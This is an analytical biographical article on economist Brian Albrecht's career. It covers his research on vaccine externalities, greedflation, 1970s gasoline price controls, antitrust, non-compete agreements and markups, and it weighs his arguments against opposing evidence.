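# Brian Albrecht's career in economics, from a Minnesota PhD to chief economist at ICLE

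## Education, early research and Kennesaw State, 2008 to 2022

Brian C. Albrecht is an American economist and, since February 2022, chief economist of the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a policy research organisation in Portland, Oregon. He works in price theory, which explains behaviour by tracing how prices adjust through supply, demand and competition. Much of his writing concerns market power, a seller's ability to raise its price above cost without losing all its customers. He has applied price theory to public disputes over vaccine mandates, inflation, large technology companies and, more recently, artificial intelligence, and has often been more sceptical of government action than his opponents.

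### From physics to economics

Albrecht entered St. Olaf College, a liberal arts college in Minnesota, on a scholarship in 2008 and graduated in 2012 with a bachelor's degree in physics and political science. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists his first teaching jobs there, as an assistant in introductory astronomy and then in analytical physics. He received a master's degree in the economics of public policy from the Barcelona Graduate School of Economics in 2014 and moved that year to the University of Minnesota, where he earned a second master's in 2017 and a PhD in economics in 2020.

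Albrecht held a fellowship from the Mercatus Center, the Institute for Humane Studies or both in every year of his graduate work at Minnesota. Mercatus, a research centre at George Mason University in Virginia, studies markets and public policy, generally from a pro-market standpoint. Albrecht was an Adam Smith Fellow there from 2014 to 2017, an Oskar Morgenstern Fellow in 2018–19 and a visiting dissertation fellow in 2019–20. The Institute for Humane Studies is a non-profit that supports scholars working in the classical liberal tradition, which emphasises individual liberty and limited government. He was a fellow there from 2015 to 2020.

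Albrecht began teaching at Minnesota as a teaching assistant and twice won the economics department's award for that work. By 2015 he was running his own introductory microeconomics course. The next year he lectured to about 500 students at a time and helped lead the whole course. He then taught a course on comparative economic systems, followed by two years of teaching microeconomics online.

### Papers from graduate school

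Albrecht's article in the *Journal of Economic Methodology* in 2017 concerned what economists are doing when they work out an "optimal" tax. Their models start from a social welfare function, a formula that adds up everyone's well-being with a weight for each person. In a simple version, the economist looks for the tax schedule $T$ that makes

$$W = \sum_i g_i\,u_i(T)$$

as large as possible while still raising the revenue the government needs. Here $u_i$ is the well-being of person $i$, and $g_i$ is the weight on it. The usual classification puts this exercise under normative economics, the study of what ought to be, and keeps it apart from positive economics, the study of what is.

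In *Positive public economics* (2017), Albrecht argued that the two-way split misses how economists use these models. He proposed a third category, the instrumental model, which relates means to ends. In such a model, a government that holds the weights $g_i$ should choose $T$, whether or not anyone ought to hold those weights. Economists can also use the formula descriptively, working backwards from the existing tax code to the weights that would make it the best choice, and learn something about the politics that produced it. If a country taxes its top earners very lightly, the calculation may return a large weight on their well-being, which an economist can report without approving of it.

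Albrecht added that economists already judge optimal-tax models by much the same standards as positive ones. But with enough freedom in choosing the weights, almost any tax code is optimal for somebody's values. Using the models to describe a tax code is therefore informative only if evidence other than the code itself determines the weights.

His next article was about defence and economic growth. Researchers had found that strong, centralised states tend to go with growth, and defence played a large part in building such states, yet studies of military spending and growth disagreed even about the direction of the relationship. In *Preventing plunder*, Hendrickson, Salter and Albrecht (2018) tried to resolve this by arguing that wealth attracts raiders, so a society can accumulate only as much as it can defend. In their account, military technology sets that limit, and better defence raises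 growth by making it safe to own more.

To see how this would appear in data, the three economists built a model that included the ceiling and ran a Monte Carlo experiment, generating many artificial data sets from the model and checking what a statistician would find in each. Military spending and private production rose together over the long run, but the relationship was ambiguous in samples as small as the ones economists have. That would explain why earlier studies disagreed. Because the available statistics therefore cannot confirm the theory, they turned to historical examples consistent with it, which are weaker evidence because a long enough history contains examples that fit many theories.

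Albrecht's 2019 academic job-market paper, "Investment without Coordination Failures", is closer to his later concerns. Suppose that workers would train for a new machine only if firms were buying it, and firms would buy it only if workers had the training. Both sides might hold back and end up worse off. Albrecht writes on his website, *Brian C. Albrecht*, that such standoffs are not stable in competitive markets where people invest first and find partners afterwards. The stable outcomes are efficient. They are "trembling-hand perfect", meaning that they hold up even when everyone has a small chance of making a mistake. He concludes more broadly that an apparent market failure may reflect incomplete analysis instead of a real coordination problem. His best-known early application of that idea came during the pandemic.

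### The Kennesaw State post

In 2020, Albrecht became an assistant professor of economics in the Coles College of Business at Kennesaw State University, a public university in Georgia. He taught introductory macroeconomics. That September, he and Joshua Hendrickson started the newsletter *Economic Forces*.

Sources differ on when Albrecht left Kennesaw State. ICLE's profile, *Brian Albrecht*, describes him as an assistant professor "before joining ICLE in 2022", which suggests that one job ended when the other began. His own CV gives 2020 to 2023 for Kennesaw, but its end dates may be unreliable. It also ends the ICLE job in 2023, while his website still gives his ICLE title alongside a publication from 2026. Other sources support an overlap. ICLE (2022), announcing his appointment on 22 February 2022, wrote that he "is an assistant professor" at Kennesaw, and the Mises Institute's profile,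 *Brian Albrecht*, lists both posts as current. The only source with months is *Brian Albrecht* on The Org, a site that compiles organisation charts, which dates his Kennesaw job from August 2020 to May 2023. It is not a strong source, but its dates fit the others. Most likely he held both posts for about fifteen months, though he lists no teaching at Kennesaw after 2022.

### Vaccines and the inframarginal externality

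Albrecht wrote the vaccine article during that overlap, with Shruti Rajagopalan, an economist at the Mercatus Center. The working paper lists his affiliation as Kennesaw, and the published version lists ICLE. Governments were then imposing COVID-19 vaccine mandates on a large scale. In November 2021 the Biden administration announced that employers with 100 or more workers would have to ensure that their staff were vaccinated or tested weekly. The rule covered 84 million workers. The Supreme Court blocked it but allowed a separate rule for health-care workers.

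The standard economic case for vaccine mandates rests on an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one making the decision. Vaccination helps protect other people from infection, but someone deciding whether to get vaccinated has little reason to count that benefit. Some people will therefore "free-ride", skipping the vaccine and relying on the protection others provide. Economists usually recommend a subsidy first and a mandate if the subsidy falls short.

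*Inframarginal Externalities*, by Albrecht and Rajagopalan, argues that the existence of an externality is not enough to justify a policy response. Their example is a well-kept front yard, which passers-by enjoy for free. Most homeowners would keep the yard just as well if nobody walked past, because they like it themselves and it supports the value of the house, so paying them on behalf of the passers-by would change nothing. In 1962, James Buchanan and Craig Stubblebine had named this kind of externality "inframarginal", meaning that it is real but irrelevant to policy.

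A little algebra makes the condition exact. Let $b$ be what a person gains from getting vaccinated, $c$ what it costs that person in time, discomfort and side effects, and $e$ the gain to everyone else. The person gets vaccinated if $b > c$. Society as a whole benefits if $b + e > c$. The two answers differ only for people with

$$b < c < b + e.$$

When someone's own gain already exceeds the cost, $e$ doesn't affect their decision, even if it is large. The case for a mandate thus depends on how many people fall into the gap.

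Albrecht and Rajagopalan thought that few people stayed unvaccinated against COVID-19 in order to free-ride, because the vaccines mainly benefited the person vaccinated. In the last full week of December 2021, during the Omicron wave, unvaccinated Americans were about twice as likely as vaccinated ones to catch the virus but twenty times as likely to die of it. Unvaccinated people did not get that protection from vaccinated neighbours, who could still pass the virus on. They contrasted this with the combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, after which infections are rare, so the benefit to other people is large.

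The argument therefore assumes that vaccination did much more to prevent severe illness than to stop people infecting one another. According to the abstract of the published version, which Free Market Alternative's *Inframarginal externalities* (2022) reprints, the benefits are private because vaccinated people can still transmit the virus. But they may still transmit it far less than unvaccinated people do, and the working paper cites an estimate that vaccination cut the risk by half. People who never catch the virus also cannot pass it on, and the paper cites figures from 13 American jurisdictions between April and July 2021 that show an elevenfold difference in reported cases, with 112.3 per 100,000 among people not fully vaccinated and 10.1 among the fully vaccinated.

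Better evidence came later from Indiana. Twelve-year-olds could get the vaccine from May 2021, but 11-year-olds had to wait until November. Freedman, Sacks and colleagues (2023) used this gap as a natural experiment in *Direct and indirect effects of vaccines*, comparing the two age groups and the adults who lived with them. Vaccination cut the children's own infections by about 80 percent. For each case it prevented in a vaccinated child, it prevented another half a case in the rest of the household. In the paper's final version the household effect was larger, about 75 percent of the direct effect, according to the Wisconsin School of Business (2025), where Sacks teaches.

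The assumption looks too strong for the Delta wave, which the study covers, because a spillover three-quarters the size of the direct effect on infections is substantial. The assumption may hold up better for later variants and for protection that has faded. *The Ethical Significance of Post-Vaccination COVID-19 Transmission Dynamics*, a 2022 paper on the ethics of mandates, describes the vaccines' effect on transmission as "modest and temporary at best".

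The Indiana results fit the second half of the argument much better. Albrecht and Rajagopalan argued that any spillover benefits of vaccination were mostly local, reaching family and close colleagues, and that the response should be local too. They compared vaccination to littering, which nobody treats as mainly a matter for international treaties, even though a cup thrown from a car window has a tiny chance of reaching a distant ocean. Firms, clubs and associations could deal with much of the problem, and some were doing so. The grocery chain Kroger, for example, paid employees $100 to get vaccinated. A gym could require members to be vaccinated, or reserve certain hours for those who were, at little extra cost because it already checks who comes in. A supermarket would find it much harder to check every customer, so Albrecht and Rajagopalan expected shops to focus on their staff.

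Freedman and colleagues found no protective effect among schoolmates and drew a similar conclusion about policy. If the benefit stops at a person's closest contacts, private arrangements may come near the best level of vaccination, and laws that forbid private mandates do harm. If it extends to strangers on a bus, private bargaining fails and public mandates or subsidies are likely to help. But local government is a less certain remedy than local bargaining. *Indoor Vaccine Mandates in US Cities, Vaccination Behavior, and COVID-19 Outcomes*, which the Mercatus Center itself summarised, found no significant effect on vaccine uptake, cases or deaths in any of the nine cities that tried them.

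Although the vaccine was free, some states had not vaccinated a majority of their residents by the end of 2021, which seems to conflict with the claim that private incentives were strong enough. Albrecht and Rajagopalan answered that many people who refused were not free-riding. Someone who thinks the pandemic is a hoax, or that the injection contains a microchip, is not relying on the neighbours' immunity, and a mandate may only confirm their suspicion. Such people need persuading, if anything, and the case for compelling them would have to rest on paternalism or some other ground.

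The philosopher Joshua Kelsall (2024) argues in *COVID-19 vaccine refusal as unfair free-riding* that motives don't matter here. People free-ride when they benefit from a collective good without taking on a reasonable share of the burden of providing it, whatever they believe about it. The algebra gives a similar result for efficiency. A person who underrates $b$ because of a false belief still falls into the gap if $e$ is large enough, and the people around that person lose just as much.

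Kelsall also counts the lifting of restrictions and relief for hospitals as collective goods, alongside protection from infection. Albrecht and Rajagopalan had concluded that hospital overload was not a problem in countries with capable governments, whose health systems are fairly robust, and that weak governments could not enforce a universal mandate anyway. This is the weakest part of their case. Britain has a capable government, yet Kelsall points to the longer waiting lists and delayed diagnoses that COVID-19 caused in its National Health Service. A vaccine that keeps its recipient out of hospital frees a bed for someone else, even if it does not prevent transmission.

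## Economic Forces and the case for price theory, from 2020

When *Economic Forces* began in September 2020, Hendrickson was an associate professor at the University of Mississippi who worked on monetary economics, political economy and economic history. He and Albrecht wanted to work through points in price theory, which, according to Newsletterly's description, places like UCLA and Chicago used to teach.

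Albrecht called his first post "You'll have to pry supply and demand from my cold, dead hands." Barcelona GSE's *Economic Forces* told his fellow alumni that he thought it silly to have to defend supply and demand among economists, but the loudest voices online increasingly scoffed at it. By 12 September, a hostile reply, *Bang — the representative economist and supply-demand-equilibrium are dead* (2020), had dismissed supply and demand as a "one-graph-fits-all explanation" of the economy, and dismissed the rest of economics too.

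Albrecht told The Hub, a Canadian news site, that he and Hendrickson wrote the newsletter mainly for students, professors and other people who already followed economics closely. Their posts usually run to 1,500 or 2,000 words. He liked the discipline of the format, because readers, unlike students in a lecture, can leave when they get bored.

The founders had hoped for a few hundred subscribers. In November 2025, Economic Forces' *Giving Thanks for Price Theory, 2025 Edition* (2025) reported 23,000, almost 10,000 of whom had joined within the past year. In the same post, the founders announced that Albrecht was writing a book on price theory, with all new material, for Stripe Press, the publishing arm of the payments company Stripe. Play Podcasts lists 13 episodes of the Economic Forces podcast between 2021 and 2025, eight of them from 2022. The latest is a conversation with the economist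 David Beckworth about the 2025 Nobel Prize.

Both founders were probably still writing the newsletter in late 2026. In September 2025, their posts alternated weekly on its front page. Reletter's June 2026 listing for *Economic Forces* names both of them and Beckworth, and shows 302 issues, about one a week since the start.

### How the method works

Price theory starts from scarcity. Using something for one purpose means giving up another, and the opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative given up. The founders give the example of choosing between a house within walking distance of work and a lower-priced one with a 20-minute commute each way. The lower-priced house may be more expensive once the buyer counts the commuting time, the wear on the car and perhaps the need for a better car.

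In a market, prices carry information about scarcity. Albrecht borrows a phrase from Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, who calls a price "a signal wrapped in an incentive". He explained the idea to the website Human Progress with an example from the economist Friedrich Hayek. If the price of tin rises from $1 to $1.50, a manufacturer who uses tin doesn't need to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. The higher price is reason enough to use less or put off production.

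An economist who wants to explain why tin became more expensive has to know more than the manufacturer does, starting with whether supply or demand shifted. If a mine closed, supply fell, and people should be buying less tin at the higher price. If somebody found a new use for tin, demand rose, and they should be buying more. Since the price rises in both cases, the economist also has to look at the quantity, and can then often tell which one happened.

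The economist then follows the change into related markets. Some makers of tin cans may switch to aluminium, which raises the price of aluminium for its other users. Finally, the economist considers how people respond to the higher tin price. At $1.50, recycling scrap or reopening a low-grade mine may become profitable, and some of the original price increase will then disappear.

Albrecht thinks policymakers skip that last step most often. In *Economics Still Matters for Policy* (Albrecht, 2024), he argues that a policy's effects depend on how people respond to it, whatever its designers intended. He suggests asking why nobody has already made an obviously good change, what prevents a private solution, and how people might adjust in ways that defeat the policy's purpose.

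He applies the same reasoning to prices that governments set. A grocer who prices bananas too low sells out early and loses money that customers would have paid, so he will probably charge more the next day. An official who makes the same mistake doesn't lose that money, so he has less reason to correct the price.

As part of the method, Albrecht and Hendrickson also presume efficiency, expecting people to have made most of the trades that would leave everyone better off. An arrangement that looks wasteful may therefore have a benefit the economist has missed. In an example they take from the economist Steven Cheung, diners at a buffet eat until another plate is worth nothing to them, even though the food costs the restaurant something. But the restaurant saves on waiters and on measuring portions, and evidently saves more than the extra food costs.

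They add that the world could still be better, since an invention can remove a constraint that everyone had been working around. But the presumption is dangerous, because an economist who can always suppose another hidden cost can make any arrangement look efficient. The buffet explanation is good because someone can check it by counting waiters, and other applications of the method need a similar check.

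### Why theory lost ground

Albrecht makes much the same complaint about the theories that displaced price theory. From the 1970s to the 1990s, he told The Hub, economists turned increasingly to game theory, which studies situations where each person's best choice depends on what others choose. A theorist can change who moves first, or who knows what, and get a different result. Journals reward novelty, so new models multiplied. He thinks that by the early 1990s, theory had come to mean making up any story you wanted.

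Economists then turned to data to find out which stories were true. Albrecht accepts that they had legitimate reasons for this, but would rather have restricted the theory in the first place. Supply and demand rule out many explanations before anyone collects data. But Albrecht said that when he tried to publish papers whose message was simply "it's supply and demand", reviewers found them trivial.

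The case for the data-led approach is that supply and demand often show the direction of an effect but not its size, and policy frequently depends on the size. The vaccine argument, for example, needed the Indiana data to estimate the size of the spillover. A natural experiment can also contradict a theorist's expectations. Albrecht acknowledged that several good studies had found higher wages after American states banned non-compete agreements, though he saw theoretical reasons for workers and firms to sign them. He gave theory more weight than most economists would, and described his confidence in it as partly "an internal feeling" after more than a decade in the subject.

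### The dispute over greedflation

American inflation rose from about 2 percent a year to a peak of 9 percent in 2022. Company profits rose too, and some commentators blamed "greedflation", arguing that firms had used the pandemic and the war in Ukraine as an excuse to raise prices.

Albrecht's first objection is that a constant cannot explain a change, and companies were presumably just as greedy in 2019. He told Human Progress that blaming inflation on greed is like blaming a plane crash on gravity, which is always there. He makes the same argument about concentrated markets, which also existed before inflation rose.

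His second objection concerns total spending. If oil becomes more expensive, people with the same number of dollars as before must spend less on something else, and that weaker demand holds down other prices. He accepts that the two effects may not cancel completely, but doubts that a rise in one price, even an important one, could produce 9 percent inflation by itself.

A simple approximation makes the argument sharper. Total spending equals the average price of goods times the quantity sold, so

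$$\text{inflation} \approx \text{growth in spending} - \text{growth in output}.$$

If spending grows by 4 percent a year and output by 2 percent, inflation is 2 percent. With the same spending growth, inflation can reach 9 percent only if output shrinks by 5 percent. If output has not fallen that much, spending must have grown faster, and Albrecht looks for the cause in government spending and the Federal Reserve. In *Greed and corporate concentration do not cause inflation*, Albrecht (2024) draws the stronger conclusion that monetary policy determines inflation.

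The most developed theory on the other side is "sellers' inflation", from the economists Isabella Weber and Evan Wasner, and it does not rely on a sudden rise in greed. In their account, a large firm usually hesitates to raise its price because customers may go to a rival. When a shock raises costs across a whole industry, each firm can expect its rivals to raise prices too, so the risk of losing customers is much smaller and the firms coordinate without having to talk to each other.

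The Sling, a publication on competition policy, published a defence of the theory that responds directly to Albrecht's first objection. Sellers' inflation begins with changes, namely the pandemic, the stimulus payments, broken supply chains and the invasion of Ukraine. The theory assumes that firms seek profit, as do nearly all standard models of firms. Market power can amplify a shock even if it stays constant. The gravity comparison is therefore a sound objection to the slogan, but it largely doesn't apply to this theory.

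Research by Paul Scanlon, which Trinity College Dublin described in 2026, suggests that market power may also change, which is the kind of change Albrecht asks for. When economy-wide shocks are common, shoppers tend to blame them for any price increase. That gives firms more market power and lets them widen their margins, especially on goods such as groceries, where people have less reason to compare prices at length.

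His second objection is harder to answer, because firms can raise all their prices together only if buyers spend more or buy less. *Greed?*, a discussion paper from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, finds a related difficulty. A shift of income towards profits can reduce demand and push inflation down, because the extra profits go to asset owners, who tend to spend less of each additional dollar than other people do. Part of this effect disappears if the model also includes business investment.

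Both sides accept that there were shocks and that stimulus raised demand. They disagree about how firms responded to the extra demand, and high profits alone don't show which side is right. Albrecht told Fortune (2023) that theories of profit-led inflation were describing the "standard cyclical component to profits". In a boom, prices often rise before wages and other costs catch up, so profits grow even if firms behave as they always have. A better test would be whether, among industries that faced similar shocks, margins rose more where firms had more market power. For now, Albrecht has the better explanation of why inflation as a whole could stay so high, but his arguments don't rule out that market power made prices rise faster or further in some industries.

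The dispute also affects what governments should do. If firms are amplifying a shock, a temporary price cap looks attractive. Albrecht expects caps to cause shortages, and his most detailed evidence comes from the 1970s.

### Gasoline in 1974

President Nixon froze American wages and prices in August 1971, and oil remained under controls after most other prices were free again. The Arab oil embargo began in October 1973, and by January the world price of oil had tripled. By February 1974 the United States had about 9 percent less gasoline than it would normally have used. In *Chaos and Misallocation under Price Controls*, Albrecht, Tabarrok and Whitmeyer (2026) ask why this modest shortfall hurt some places so badly and others not at all. They used an American Automobile Association survey of filling stations from February 1974, and their sample covers 48 states. Of the stations surveyed,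 62.3 percent were operating normally, 27.6 percent were limiting purchases and 10.1 percent had run out. More than 90 percent were rationing or empty in Connecticut and Massachusetts, while none reported a problem in Idaho, Montana, Utah, Wyoming and Hawaii.

In the explanation, a supplier can deliver to either Idaho or Connecticut, and Idaho is one cent a gallon cheaper to reach. In an ordinary market, the supplier sends a few more tankers to Idaho, the price falls there and rises in Connecticut, and the advantage soon disappears. Under a national price ceiling, every gallon sells for the same price in either state. The one-cent advantage doesn't shrink as more tankers arrive, so the supplier keeps sending fuel to Idaho until drivers there want no more.

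In the model, suppliers choose the quantity $q_i$ for each market $i$ to minimise

$$\sum_i c_i q_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i q_i = \bar{Q}, \quad 0 \le q_i \le \bar{q}_i,$$

where $c_i$ is the cost of delivery, $\bar{Q}$ is the total supply and $\bar{q}_i$ is the most that market $i$ will buy at the ceiling price. The solution is to fill the cheapest market, then the next cheapest, until the fuel runs out. At most one market gets part of what it wants, and those after it get nothing. If two markets have almost equal costs, a pipeline repair can reverse their order and move a large amount of fuel from one to the other. The three economists call this result the Chaos Theorem. In their simulation of 100 cities, with small random differences in delivery cost, about 30 received no gasoline at all. Each new draw of the costs left a different set of cities without fuel.

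Economics textbooks usually measure the harm from a price ceiling with the Harberger triangle, the value lost because people buy less of the good. Albrecht and colleagues assume at the cautious end that a 1 percent rise in price reduces purchases by 0.2 percent. Getting people to use 9 percent less would then take a price rise of about 45 percent, and the triangle is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.09 \times 0.45 \approx 0.02,$$

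or 2 percent of what people spent on gasoline before the crisis. This assumes that the remaining fuel goes to the drivers who value it most. The study estimates the further loss when it doesn't.

That loss depends on what drivers at the empty stations would have paid, which nobody observed, so the economists calculated the smallest and largest losses consistent with a range of demand curves. The loss from sending fuel to the wrong places was between 1.09 and 8.75 times the triangle, or 2.2 to 17.7 percent of earlier spending. Near the top of the range, a gallon was worth 2.5 times the pre-crisis price in Connecticut and only 0.7 times that price in Montana. If no driver would have paid more than four times the pre-crisis price, the upper limit falls to 6.12 times the triangle.

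Albrecht's (2026) claim in *Price controls cause chaos* that the method does not require assuming a demand curve is only partly true. The survey recorded whether stations had fuel but not how many gallons they sold, so the economists used a straight-line demand curve to estimate that normally operating stations sold 6 percent more than usual. For sales to add up to the total, the other stations must have sold about 66 percent of their usual amount.

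The misallocation loss depends heavily on this estimate. If the normal stations had sold just their usual amount, the others would have sold about 76 percent of theirs, and the gap between the two groups would be smaller. With straight-line demand, the loss grows with the square of that gap, so it would fall by nearly two-thirds. If every market has the same demand slope, the study's figure would drop from about 4.4 times the triangle to about 1.6 times. The misallocation loss would still exceed the loss from the shortage itself, but by much less.

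The survey is also a weak test of the theorem, because suppliers were not free to choose the cheapest destinations. A federal programme was already allocating fuel in proportion to what buyers had received in 1972, with exceptions for farming, defence and other priorities. Some of the pattern may therefore reflect an outdated formula. Albrecht and colleagues reply that price controls created the demand for that programme. In 1973 Senator Walter Mondale told Congress that more than 150 independent stations had closed in Minnesota and called for mandatory allocation. The New England Fuel Institute later argued against ending the programme while price controls remained, because without it some distributors had received no supply. These statements support the claim that price controls led to mandatory allocation, but they don't establish how much of the 1974 pattern came from each.

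The study became topical again in 2026, when conflict with Iran raised gasoline prices and some people proposed a cap. The Financial Times used it in a column on price ceilings, according to ICLE's *Brian Albrecht Mentioned in the Financial Times on Fuel Price Controls*. Supporters of a cap can object that the study measures value by what people will pay, which depends partly on their income, and that the three economists deliberately leave out redistribution. Martin Weitzman showed in 1977 that rationing can do better than prices when people have similar needs but unequal incomes. But a system that shared fuel according to need would be very unlikely to have left Idaho with no shortage while more than 90 percent of Connecticut's stations were rationing or empty.

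## Chief economist at ICLE and work on competition policy, from 2022

ICLE named Albrecht chief economist in February 2022, while he was still on the faculty at Kennesaw State. He took over from Eric Fruits, who stayed on as a senior scholar. The job is to bring economic theory and statistical evidence into ICLE's research. Much of Albrecht's work in the role has been on competition policy, in academic papers, newspaper articles and posts for ICLE's blog, Truth on the Market.

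ICLE applies economics to legal and regulatory questions. Its founder and president, Geoffrey Manne, is the son of Henry Manne, a founder of the field of law and economics. ICLE dedicates its work to Henry Manne and the economist Armen Alchian, and says it wants policies that promote consumer welfare and growth. In antitrust, that usually means asking whether a company's conduct raises prices or lowers quality, regardless of the company's size. ICLE generally opposes broader antitrust enforcement and new rules for technology companies, though it lists Steve Salop and Hal Singer, economists who favour stronger enforcement, among its scholars and affiliates.

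According to ICLE's *About Us* page, the organisation takes no government grants, does no "contract" research and is funded privately by "affiliated institutions, industry partners, and individuals". The page doesn't name specific funders or give amounts, so readers can't tell from it whether companies that benefit from ICLE's positions also fund its work. This is a good reason to check Albrecht's arguments against outside evidence, but it doesn't make them wrong.

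### Size, market power and the Meta case

Albrecht thinks a large market share is poor evidence of market power, because a company can win customers by charging less. Antitrust agencies often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the companies' market shares:

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_i s_i^2.$$

Two companies that each have 50 percent of the market give an index of 5,000. If one of them finds a cheaper way to make the product, cuts its price and takes 80 percent of the market, the index rises to 6,800 even though customers are paying less. If the two merge instead, the index rises to 10,000 and the price may well go up. A rise in the index therefore doesn't show whether a company grew by lowering prices or by removing a competitor.

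Albrecht extends the argument to some mergers. Boeing and Lockheed Martin combined their rocket-launch divisions in 2006, which left the United States with close to a monopoly. In *The Archives*, he suggests that the merger may still have been good for consumers, taxpayers and perhaps even competition. He is similarly cautious about markups (the ratio of a product's price to the cost of producing one more unit), which he points out can rise because the product has improved.

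He applied this scepticism to Meta in 2022. That July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued to stop Meta from buying Within, which made a virtual-reality fitness app called Supernatural. Meta already sold a leading virtual-reality headset and owned Beat Saber, a game that many people played for exercise. The FTC argued that Meta had the money and engineers to build its own fitness app. Buying Within instead, it said, would deprive customers of a future competitor and remove the competitive pressure that Meta's possible entry put on existing apps.

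In a Dispatch article quoted by The Hub, Albrecht compared the case to breaking up Yahoo or Ask Jeeves in the early days of internet search. He told his interviewer that people judge a market by how it looks today, citing headlines about Nokia's "monopoly" just before the iPhone came out.

That is a good argument for patience with a company that leads a young market, but it is less helpful for judging a merger. Google was an independent company when it overtook Yahoo. If Yahoo had bought Google early on, people might have waited much longer for a better search engine.

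In January 2023, Judge Edward Davila refused to block the purchase. He accepted that dedicated virtual-reality fitness apps were a separate market, and that a merger could be illegal because it removed a potential competitor. But he found too little evidence that Meta would have built its own app. Meta completed the purchase in February, and the FTC dropped the case the same month. The judge's reasons for ruling against the FTC were narrower than Albrecht's reasons for doubting the case.

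According to his website, Albrecht believes many of the government's cases against Google, Meta and Apple lack clear consumer harm. Courts have partly disagreed. Federal judges ruled against Google over search in 2024 and advertising technology in 2025, while Meta won the FTC's case over Instagram and WhatsApp in November 2025. The search case gave some support to his warning that remedies can hurt consumers. The judge let Google keep paying phone and browser makers to feature its search engine, partly because losing that money could harm those companies and their users.

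### The case against a national ban on non-competes

A non-compete agreement stops a worker from joining a competitor for some time after leaving a job. In January 2023 the FTC proposed banning these agreements nationwide and cancelling existing ones, with few exceptions. *FTC Proposal Jumps The Gun On Banning Noncompetes* (Gilman and Albrecht, 2023) cited a 2014 survey estimate that about 18 percent of American workers had a non-compete.

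In *Why I'm a Skeptic of a Noncompete Ban*, Albrecht (2023) wrote that employers abuse non-competes, and that he would probably include them in any list of things to do about employers' power over workers. He objected to a single rule for nearly every worker in the country, but told The Hub that he wasn't arguing against state bans or against courts that refuse to enforce the worst contracts.

His main theoretical argument is that non-competes protect an employer's investment in training. Suppose an employer spends $10,000 on training that makes a worker $8,000 a year more productive. If the worker stays for three years at the same pay, the employer gains a net $14,000. But a competitor that spent nothing on the training can immediately offer the worker a $5,000 raise and still make money. An employer who expects this may not offer the training, and a non-compete removes the risk.

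There are other ways to remove it. Albrecht himself mentions bonuses and shares that workers receive only if they stay, and workers can also help pay for training by accepting lower wages at the start. The argument explains why some employers and workers would want a non-compete, but it doesn't establish that a ban would reduce training by much.

He also treats a contract's persistence as some evidence that it is efficient. In 2022 he published a paper with Hendrickson and Salter that models politics as an evolutionary process in which competition gradually selects efficient policies. He applies the same presumption of efficiency to non-competes, because many employers and workers keep signing them. He told The Hub that this presumption is stronger where people can leave. Someone who goes to one of two neighbouring coffee shops every day probably likes it, but regulars at the only coffee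 shop in town may not like theirs.

That condition is a problem for his case, because a non-compete makes it harder to leave. Workers can still refuse to sign, but only if they notice the clause and have another offer. Albrecht writes that hourly workers are less likely than salaried ones to read non-competes or negotiate over them, so the presumption should be especially weak for hourly workers. He also considers the objection that non-competes became common only in recent decades, and answers that a ban would persuade him more if it came from a democratic bargain instead of what he saw as the FTC chair's ideological agenda. But who imposes a ban doesn't affect whether the contracts have lasted long enough to earn his trust.

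The best evidence against his view came from states that had changed their laws. Oregon banned non-competes for hourly workers in 2008. Michael Lipsitz and Evan Starr found that hourly wages there rose by 2 to 3 percent overall. If the whole gain went to the roughly one in seven workers who had signed a non-compete, their wages rose by 14 to 21 percent. Hawaii banned non-competes for new technology workers in 2015, and Natarajan Balasubramanian and colleagues found that new hires' wages rose by 4 percent and job mobility by 11 percent. The FTC applied the Oregon result to the whole economy and predicted that its ban would raise wages by about $300 billion a year.

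Albrecht accepted the studies but not their use to predict the effects of a national ban. Oregon's ban took effect as the country entered a severe recession, and it covered only hourly workers. Some employers could avoid it by putting workers on salaries, which wouldn't work under a national ban. Hawaii has a small technology industry, and its law also banned agreements not to poach clients or colleagues. He added that when every employer in the country changes its contracts at once, wages and training may adjust in ways that a study of one state cannot detect.

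The objections make the $300 billion figure very uncertain, but they are weaker against a narrower policy. Oregon's results are direct evidence about hourly workers, who are also the least likely to have understood what they signed.

Liyan Shi did weigh lost training against lost mobility, using a model fitted to data on American public companies, and found that the best policy was close to a complete ban on noncompetes. Albrecht called the paper impressive but doubted that results from executives at public companies apply to everyone else. He said that someone with no prior view should follow even a single study, but he had a prior view and wanted more research before a national ban made it harder to learn from differences between states.

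In a University of Chicago poll, 43 percent of economists were also uncertain whether a noncompete ban would substantially raise wages in the affected industries, though more agreed than disagreed. *A Review of the Economic Evidence on Noncompete Agreements* concludes that the research does not clearly support a near-total ban but may support bans in some contexts.

The FTC adopted its non-compete rule in April 2024, and Albrecht again questioned the research behind it, according to ICLE's *Brian Albrecht on Noncompete Agreements*. Ada Brown, a federal judge in Texas, set the rule aside that August, before it took effect. She ruled that the FTC had no authority to issue it and had relied on studies of state policies to justify a ban broader than any state's. The second finding is close to Albrecht's objection. The FTC abandoned its appeal in September 2025. State laws on non-competes remain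 in force.

### Markups and business dynamism

In the same essay on non-competes, Albrecht wrote that he wasn't convinced markups were rising. In his next project, he studied what would follow if they were. American businesses have been opening, closing, hiring and laying off workers at lower rates than they used to, which economists call declining business dynamism. A common explanation is rising market power. A company with market power has less reason to expand when its costs fall, because it would have to lower its price to sell much more. As a result, fewer workers move to it from other companies. Powerful companies may also keep new ones out.

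With Ryan Decker, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, Albrecht tested this explanation in "Markups and business dynamism across industries". It appeared in the *International Journal of Industrial Organization* in 2026, two years after an early version that Albrecht's RePEc page lists as a Federal Reserve note. They compared the change in each industry's markup with the change in its dynamism. The comparison amounts to fitting a line,

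$$\Delta d_j = \alpha + \beta\,\Delta m_j + \varepsilon_j,$$

where $\Delta m_j$ is the change in industry $j$'s markup, $\Delta d_j$ is the change in its dynamism and $\varepsilon_j$ is whatever the line fails to explain. If rising markups reduce dynamism, $\beta$ should be negative. Albrecht and Decker found a correlation that was either zero or positive. Industries with larger increases in markups had, if anything, smaller declines in dynamism.

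This is good evidence against the simplest version of the market power story, in which each industry's markup reduces its own dynamism. But $\alpha$ captures any decline that all industries share, so the comparison cannot detect harm that spreads across the whole economy. It also cannot establish causation, because a new technology might attract many start-ups to an industry and let the best of them charge high markups, which would hide any damage from the markups.

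Economists also have to estimate markups, and random errors in the estimates pull $\beta$ towards zero. A zero correlation is therefore weaker evidence than a positive one, which random errors alone would not be expected to produce.

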